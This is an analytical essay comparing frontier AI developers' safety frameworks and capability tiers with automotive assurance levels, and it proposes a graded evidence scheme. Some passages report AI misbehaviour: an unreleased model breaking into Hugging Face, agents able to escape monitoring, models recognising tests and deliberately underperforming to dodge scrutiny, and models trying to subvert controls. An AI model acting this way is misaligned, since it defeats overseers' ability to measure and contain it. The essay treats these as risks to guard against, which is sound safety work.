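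In one case, the capability tier affects how independent the review must be. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, written by its own specialists and approved by the chief executive and another company officer. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic. A model that reaches only CB-2 would not require an outside review, although the trust that helps govern the company can request one at any time.

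### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, because the model could do damage inside the company or if stolen.

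The framework does not give every worrying ability a tier. OpenAI was still developing threat models for several, including a model's ability to copy itself and its tendency to deliberately underperform on tests. It moved persuasion out of the framework.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it barely specifies the level of assurance that safeguards need. It also notes that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

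OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November do not include a new version, so the April 2025 version still seems to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework for legal requirements in California and the European Union, but kept the April 2025 framework as the foundation.

### Google DeepMind: critical and tracked levels

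Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) as the points at which a model could pose a severe risk if the company added no further mitigations. Similarly, ISO 26262 has teams rate an item as if it had no safety mechanisms. The CCLs cover misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment.

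Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, says these levels sit below the CCLs and trigger a proportionate assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant. With only a single high threshold, a developer has little formal reason to act until a model has nearly crossed it. The tracked level gives the developer a reason to act earlier.

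Reaching a CCL also changes what evidence is required. Google DeepMind (2025) reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant CCL. For the levels concerning AI research, it extends the review to large-scale internal use. This is the clearest link between a tier and required evidence in the three schemes, but the framework only sets whether a model needs a safety case and has no grades for how rigorous the case must be.

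### Astra reaches Critical

The decision about GPT-6 Astra shows how a tier works when the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI first reported its suspicion that the model had Critical capability on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Internal tests over a few days had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. After also considering expert assessments, the company decided that it could not rule out Critical capability.

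OpenAI acted before it had a firmer answer. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by 18 August OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The largest planned run and many of the projects related to Astra or cybersecurity remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

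The tier was not the only cause. A different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would have paused because of the test results alone.

On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the designation means Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still intended to release the model, with stronger safeguards.

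The step from "cannot rule out" to Critical took 25 days. During that time, OpenAI put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe. Breier and Hou's gate likewise requires a team to rate car hardware as unprotected until the team has evidence of resistance. The weakness in OpenAI's case was timing, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development and the company could suspect the level only after training the model far enough to test it. A car maker using Annex E can assign CAL 4 to the brakes before it writes any code.

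### Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1 but not CB-2

In September 2026, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The two thresholds concern different people, although they look like consecutive steps. CB-1 concerns someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns a team that has millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities, and lacks only the expertise of one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The weapons at CB-2 must also be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

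Under the definitions, a model could reach CB-2 without reaching CB-1. It could in principle supply the specialist knowledge that a professional laboratory lacks and still be unable to guide a beginner through basic laboratory work. By contrast, a part that meets ASIL D also meets the requirements of ASIL B.

The finding had little effect on the strength of the safeguards. At CB-1, Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections. Had it found CB-2, its own plan would have called for protections at least as strong, covering a wider range of uses. It would also have had to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and share recommendations for early detection with policymakers. The recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to meet, is much stricter. Under it, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to steal the model or reliably get past the safeguards.

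The wording of a threshold also matters when comparing findings over time. Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 to match the threat more closely, so earlier findings of "not CB-2" used a slightly different threshold from the one applied to Opus 5.5. "CAL 3" without further detail in a car contract is ambiguous for a similar reason.

### A threshold that reviewers read differently

Of Anthropic's four thresholds, only the one for automated research includes numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. Anthropic defines this acceleration as progress at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

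Doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling its yearly result. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, a year contains two normal years' progress, so the figure is

$$9 \times 9 = 81.$$

METR spent 11 weeks on the question with access to confidential data. It estimated that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure it called uncertain. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the uncertainty ranged from about 1.3 to 3, with the threshold of 2 well inside that range. He quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thought the evidence showed that Anthropic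 had already crossed the threshold. This may be partly because the policy counts acceleration the company expects as well as what it has observed.

Measuring the rate of progress is not enough, because someone also has to judge how fast progress would have been without AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had already found such judgements difficult in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

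A reader cannot easily check either view. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

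Later in November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This second-hand report is weak evidence that Anthropic had declared the research threshold crossed.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days he recommended in the same post. The July version of the policy has no waiting period of this kind at any threshold.

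### Security levels for model weights

A trained model is a large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, remove its safeguards and keep it for good. Unlike a car maker that finds a flaw in its braking software, the developer cannot update a stolen copy.

In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for weights according to the attacker that the protection should probably stop.

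| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies |

IEC 62443 grades industrial security on the same principle, and RAND's levels also resemble the TAF. But the points method in ISO/SAE 21434 gives the same rating to every attack that scores 25 points or more, so it does not distinguish an attack that takes a criminal group seven months from one that takes a state agency several years. Carmakers may rarely need that distinction, but it determines how much AI developers spend on security.

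The policies use RAND's levels sparingly. In version 3.1 of its policy, Google DeepMind raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Anthropic recommends that the industry have security roughly at SL4 for CB-2 and for automated research. Its own plan for automated research includes research projects aimed at unprecedented security, but no commitment to reach SL4 by the time a model crosses the threshold.

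Anthropic also makes the required security depend on which potential attackers remain. Developers that submit to a credible safety regime would not need to protect their weights from each other, so security could be lower if more of the industry joined. A TAF has no equivalent adjustment for good behaviour by potential attackers.

A security level defined by the attackers it covers is only as clear as the list of those attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic kept the name of its ASL-3 security standard but changed a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

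Strength can also be tested, and Anthropic has set at least one target that allows this. The target was for its internal attempts to bypass its chemical and biological weapons classifiers to match or beat those of everyone in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal with an automated system on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company made the comparison itself, and better attacks improve security only if someone fixes the weaknesses they reveal.

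### The tiers beside the car scales

The table compares the three schemes with the ratings that car makers use. It includes attack feasibility because that rating is closest to what most capability tests measure.

| Car rating | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Catastrophic harm only | Severe harm only | Severe harm only |
| Exposure | Not rated, but reliance on the model counts for misalignment | Not rated | Not rated |
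| Controllability | Not rated, but sabotage must have irreversible effects | Not rated | Not rated |
| Attack vector | Ordinary use, theft and insiders, without grades | Not graded | Not graded |
| Attack feasibility | How much the model helps an attacker | How far the model adds to routes to severe harm | How far the model adds to severe risk |
| TAF | Resistance to misuse and theft, with SL4 recommended at the top | Safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently | Security Level 2+ for misuse, plus safeguards on use |
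| CAL | Outside review for automated research in some cases | No graded equivalent | Safety case at a CCL |

AI capability tiers have no real counterpart to exposure and controllability. This makes sense for misuse, because an attacker can often cancel both, as with cars, and a public model is always available to attackers. The omission is harder to defend for harm that a model causes by itself. A model that drafts letters and one that runs a company's servers could have the same abilities, but the second is much more often in a position to do damage. Anthropic's misalignment threshold partly accounts for this by applying to systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets.

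Controllability could matter too. Public health agencies might contain one outbreak but not another, and a company can restore some damaged systems from backups but not others. No developer rates controllability. A developer that tried would have trouble estimating it, as car makers do with drivers' reactions, and would have far fewer incidents to learn from.

The tiers use severity only as an entry condition. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Lesser harms fall outside the scheme, so severity can't separate one tier from the next as it separates ASIL B from ASIL D. A model that could help thieves empty ordinary bank accounts might do a great deal of harm without reaching any tier.

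Anthropic's recommendation for automated research keeps the attack vector as a list of routes. The developer must defend against users, thieves and its own staff, up to the chief executive. Annex E sets a lower level for attacks that need physical access, but the recommendation doesn't relax its requirements for any route. Breier and Hou's findings on hardware suggest that this is safer, because access that looks difficult may be needed only once.

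Of the ratings that have a counterpart in AI capability tiers, the CAL has the weakest one. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough, and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. A buyer can at least compare a CAL 2 supplier's tests with the examples in the draft specification, but there is no such list for comparing two AI developers that both claim a "strong argument".

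## What could graded assurance for AI capability tiers look like?

Several groups have proposed ways to grade the evidence about AI. The older proposals cover AI components in machines, such as a car's pedestrian detector, and the newer ones cover the general-purpose models that developers sort into tiers.

### Integrity levels for AI parts

IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, advises against using AI in serious safety functions (SIL 2 or above) because AI can make a design harder to understand, predict and verify, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). ISO 26262 gave no such advice because it did not mention AI. Railways avoid AI for life-critical tasks such as spotting an obstacle on the track, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

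*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a simple way to assign an integrity level to an AI component. A hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box and considers only what happens if it behaves wrongly, so the analysis is the same whether or not the system contains a neural network. The team can use it to determine how much integrity the function needs, but not to show that a neural network has that integrity, because a reviewer cannot read millions of learned numbers like lines of code.

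Diemert and colleagues (2023) took up that problem in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*. They combine the ordinary SIL of the function with the complexity of the AI part's task, judged by how much its inputs and outputs can vary. They use the resulting AI-SIL to recommend suitable development and testing methods. Two parts that could do equal harm may therefore need different amounts of work. For example, a network that smooths a temperature reading has a simpler task than one that finds pedestrians in camera images.

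This factor would be less useful for general-purpose models, because nearly all of them would be at the complex end of the scale. A chatbot, for example, accepts any text and may answer the same question differently each time.

*A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) starts from the AI method instead. Its model estimates which SIL a system using that method could achieve. A buyer could then compare this estimate with the SIL that the hazard analysis calls for.

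ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It covers AI in the electronics of series-production vehicles. The risks it addresses include output insufficiencies, where an AI component gives a wrong answer although nothing has broken, as when a camera system misses a pedestrian in a dark coat.

The published scope of ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains. It mentions no integrity levels. The contents list of the August 2024 draft includes metrics and thresholds, examples of development measures, and data requirements. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to an object detection system.

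The grade can still come from ISO 26262. An AI part that triggers emergency braking would inherit the ASIL of its safety goal like any other part, and the manufacturer would use ISO/PAS 8800 to argue that the part is good enough.

### Assurance levels for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI developers by outside experts, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

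| Level | What the auditors can see | What they can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safety filters on or off, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that only skilled testers could bring out, undisclosed systems, any concealment |
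| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing power, staff in several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, policies that staff do not follow | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full, training data, any system or decision they ask about | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
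| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all activity, the hardware itself, sites they can inspect at short notice | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks |

An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks, and the auditors accept most of what the company tells them. They might report finding no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 audit takes months and relies mostly on evidence that the auditors gather themselves. They might report that they reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its release rules. AAL-3 takes years of continuous oversight, and AAL-4 would have to convince even a rival government.

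Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million a year. In January 2026, when they wrote, only AAL-1 was feasible. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 could possibly follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

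Higher AALs and CALs both call for broader, deeper and more independent work. But a CAL governs the engineers' own work, while an AAL covers only the work of outside auditors. A high AAL therefore doesn't show that a developer's safeguards are good, because an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that they are poor.

An AAL also describes a whole company at the higher levels, whereas a CAL applies to one cybersecurity goal. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one part and draws conclusions about the whole. For instance, an auditor might test the public version of a model without learning that staff use another version with fewer safeguards.

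The proposal has no equivalent of Annex E, which derives a level from facts about a threat. Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for every frontier system and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. The level therefore depends on how advanced a developer is, with little regard to what its model could do or who can reach it. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave the finer choices open.

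### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases for the training stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case normally supports a decision to deploy a system. But a model can do damage during training if it has tools and escapes its test environment.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company would like these documents to become full safety cases but admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

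Under the initial guidelines, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, have a system that alerts staff and pauses a run before it causes harm, and avoid rewarding models for cheating on their tasks. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside and outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

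Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) covered those uses too. A model passes from sandboxed research to use by employees and then to release, with a safety review before each step. OpenAI judges whether the protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access at each stage, but the post defines no grades for the evidence behind that judgement.

On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that companies show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues, and on other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare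 between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity might therefore show that a model needs reassessment, but it would be a poor guide to how much harm the model could cause.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have also started to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six people from METR have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture.

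Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for such evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge in public |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

These tiers grade what evaluators may examine and report, which affects how much their conclusions can be trusted. METR's access at tier 3 looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-3, because AAL-3 requires complete access to the models. At tier 1, Anthropic could truthfully say that independent experts had examined a model even though the experts needed Anthropic's permission to publish.

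OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. The team will look at training, testing and use by OpenAI's staff, and at whether anybody could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

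The terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, objected that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

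Apollo's publication terms, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how a company can limit the evidence an evaluator publishes without suppressing its conclusion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and may also explain how redactions weaken its case.

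### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law includes detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. California and New York, the other two states with comparable laws, do not require audits.

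The auditor checks whether a developer meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must cover, including catastrophic risk assessment, cybersecurity and risks from the developer's own use of its models. But the developer writes the framework, so an auditor might confirm that a company had faithfully carried out a weak one.

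Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. Summaries of the law mention no assurance levels, so two developers could both pass audits of very different depth.

The industry may fill this gap. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If the body defined levels of evidence, the developers would set the rules for their own audits, much as chip makers would if they wrote their own CAL profile.

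### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is hypothetical, and no published proposal contains it. It uses the logic of Annex E to decide how rigorous the evidence about a model should be, and sets the strength of the safeguards separately.

The developer first rates the worst harm that the model could plausibly make possible without any safeguards:

- **Moderate (1 point)**: fraud or disruption that ordinary institutions can repair.
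- **Major (2 points)**: deaths or damage in the billions of dollars, but below the severe class.
- **Severe (3 points)**: thousands of deaths or damage in the hundreds of billions, which is roughly where OpenAI's framework begins.

It then rates the access route, the counterpart of the attack vector. A sealed test environment scores 1. A public interface scores 2, because anyone can try to misuse the model but the developer can monitor, update and withdraw it. An internal agent with tools also scores 2, because few people can use it but it can act on the company's own systems, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Open weights, which anyone can download, score 3 because the developer can no longer update or withdraw them.

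If $h$ is the harm and $r$ the route, the evidence grade is

$$g = h + r - 2,$$

with 0 counted as 1.

| Harm | Sealed test environment | Internal agent with tools | Public interface | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Moderate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each grade sets the four qualities that a CAL scales in draft PAS 8475. Much of the content of grades 2 to 4 comes from AAL-1 to AAL-3. Each row adds to the one above it.

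| Grade | Breadth | Depth | Formality | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests of the model's abilities | Standard test sets | Summary of results and gaps | Colleagues outside the testing team |
| 2 | Attempts to get past the safeguards | Many attempts by experts, with safeguards on and off | Written safety case | Outside testers |
| 3 | Records of training and internal use, staff interviews | Auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests | Every claim tied to evidence and to conditions that would end its validity | Outside auditors who can publish without approval |
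| 4 | All major training runs and safety decisions | Full access to weights and training data | Second team checks the argument | Several audit teams that the developer does not pay |

The required strength of the safeguards depends only on the harm. Strength 1 safeguards stop a casual user, strength 2 a skilled person working for weeks, and strength 3 a well-funded team working for months. For an internal agent, the safeguards must contain the model itself. OpenAI already has its strongest models try to break out of its test systems, and strength 3 would require containment to withstand such attempts.

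Suppose a model could help someone cause severe harm by attacking power grids. If employees use it as a coding agent, it needs grade 3 evidence and strength 3 safeguards. It needs the same grade and strength if it is offered through a public interface, but the auditors would spend more time trying to get past the filters and less time reading records of what the agent did.

If the developer published the weights, the required evidence would rise to grade 4, and the safeguards would still have to reach strength 3. They probably could not, because anyone could remove them. More audits would not fix this, so the developer should not publish the weights.

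A voice-cloning model with open weights, whose worst use is ordinary fraud, would need grade 2 and strength 1. The power grid model in a sealed environment would also need grade 2, but with strength 3. A single tier number would not show this difference, just as one number could not describe both the wiring attack and the heating app.

### Where the access route is less stable than in a car

A car's attack vector seldom changes during development, but an AI developer can move a model from internal use to a public interface in a day. The developer would have to complete the evidence for the new access route before the move. OpenAI already requires a review between stages.

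A sealed environment justifies lowering a model's required grade by one only if it stays sealed. The draft of PAS 8475 raised a similar problem with a seat sensor behind a gateway nobody had built. The evidence for containment should therefore meet the grade the model would need if it escaped, which is grade 3 for a severe model.

Theft is harder to fit into the scheme, because someone who steals the weights has the same access as if they had been openly released, whatever route the developer chose. If developers counted this possibility, every severe model would need grade 4. The scheme instead treats protection against theft as part of safeguard strength, for which RAND's levels already exist. This is a weakness, because even a model that was never meant to be released could be stolen.

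The harm rating is also less stable for an AI model than for a car, because it depends on abilities that appear only after training. Before training, a developer could use the harm rating of its most capable existing model, and raise it if the new model might be more capable.

### No failure rates

An engineer from an industry that uses SILs might object that grades without failure rates are empty. A SIL 4 railway function may fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours, whereas grade 4 gives no such limit. The scheme has none because nobody could check it. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%, which takes about

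$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

tests without a failure. For 1 failure in 10,000, that is 30,000 tests. For 1 failure in 100 million hours, it is 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years.

Even these figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* argues for testing AI on inputs unlike those it learned from, where it may perform much worse. Performance drops further under attack, because attackers look for inputs that cause failures.

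Car makers also have no rates for software faults or attacks, so they grade rigour instead. The objection is still partly right, because nobody could show that grade 3 prevents more accidents than grade 2. Counting incidents by grade would not settle the question because, as with CALs, the more dangerous models would get the higher grades.

### Capabilities that outgrow a tier

An AAL-2 audit takes months, but OpenAI went from its first suspicion about Astra to a Critical rating in 25 days. It then planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, the following month. An auditor who started when one model appeared could finish after another had replaced it.

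Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors should examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year and review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, while automated monitoring tracks the parts that change daily. A finding would lapse when an assumption behind it no longer held. They concede that nobody has agreed how large a change in ability should trigger a new review.

Once a model reaches the severe harm level, further progress does not change its evidence grade. This makes the grade stable, but if every leading model were at that level, their grades would differ only by access route. Further progress would change the strength number instead. An internal agent's containment has to withstand the agent itself, so safeguards that were sufficient for one model might be too weak for the next.

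### Developers who grade themselves

Car makers set their own CALs, but an approval authority reviews their risk assessments. An AI developer that rated its own model's potential harm as "major" instead of "severe" would lower the required assurance by one grade. For an internal agent, that would remove the requirement for outside auditors who can publish without the developer's approval. The simplest fix is to have an outsider check the harm rating at every grade, since this takes much less work than a full audit.

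Even then, independence is hard to arrange. NDTV notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which staff the assessors speak to.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they audit and that firms avoid relying on one client for much of their income. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. With only a handful of frontier developers, a specialist audit firm would struggle to stay under that limit. Many experts also own shares in those companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, and Brundage and colleagues want progress on such payment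 models by the end of 2026.

There may also be too few auditors. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that Didech, an Illinois lawmaker, pointed to small specialist firms and the large accounting firms when he defended the audit requirement. Accounting firms know how to examine records and interview staff, but grades 2 and above also require people who can get a model to show its dangerous abilities.

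### A level that becomes a badge

A company could advertise a "grade 3 model" the way chip makers advertise an "ASIL D microcontroller". Buyers could misread the phrase in the same way, and they could not tell from it which model version, access route and date the auditors considered.

A grade should therefore appear only next to a claim, such as "The safeguards on this version stopped every attempt by our testers on the public interface until March, grade 3." The wording is clumsy, but a buyer could not mistake it for a general endorsement. Brundage and colleagues want a body that checks the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, partly because they fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

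Publishing the strength number beside the grade would also help, because a developer with grade 3 evidence that its safeguards reach only strength 1 would have little reason to advertise the grade.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car's brakes, an AI model may behave differently when it is being watched. Research by Apollo and OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects how they behave.

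Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it misbehaves in real use at a rate $f$, the tests will show only

$$(1 - q) \times f.$$

If $q$ were 90%, a measured rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a real rate of 1 in 100. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the error, since the model would recognise the same share of them. Reliable current values of $q$ are scarce, and $q$ is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

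Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should address this by tracking how often models recognise tests and setting limits beyond which training cannot continue. Records of real use are another safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by employees revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, although the company does not attribute this to test recognition. Grade 3 therefore includes records of internal use.

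Those records depend on the monitoring behind them. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood Research, in a three-week pilot, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring that agents could have used to escape it. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

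A model that recognises tests could also distort its harm rating by deliberately doing badly on tests of its abilities. It would then get a lower grade, with less of the scrutiny that might expose it. At AAL-2, auditors use access to the model's internals to look for such behaviour. A developer should therefore have at least grade 3 evidence, not just grade 1 tests, before rating a new model below its predecessor.
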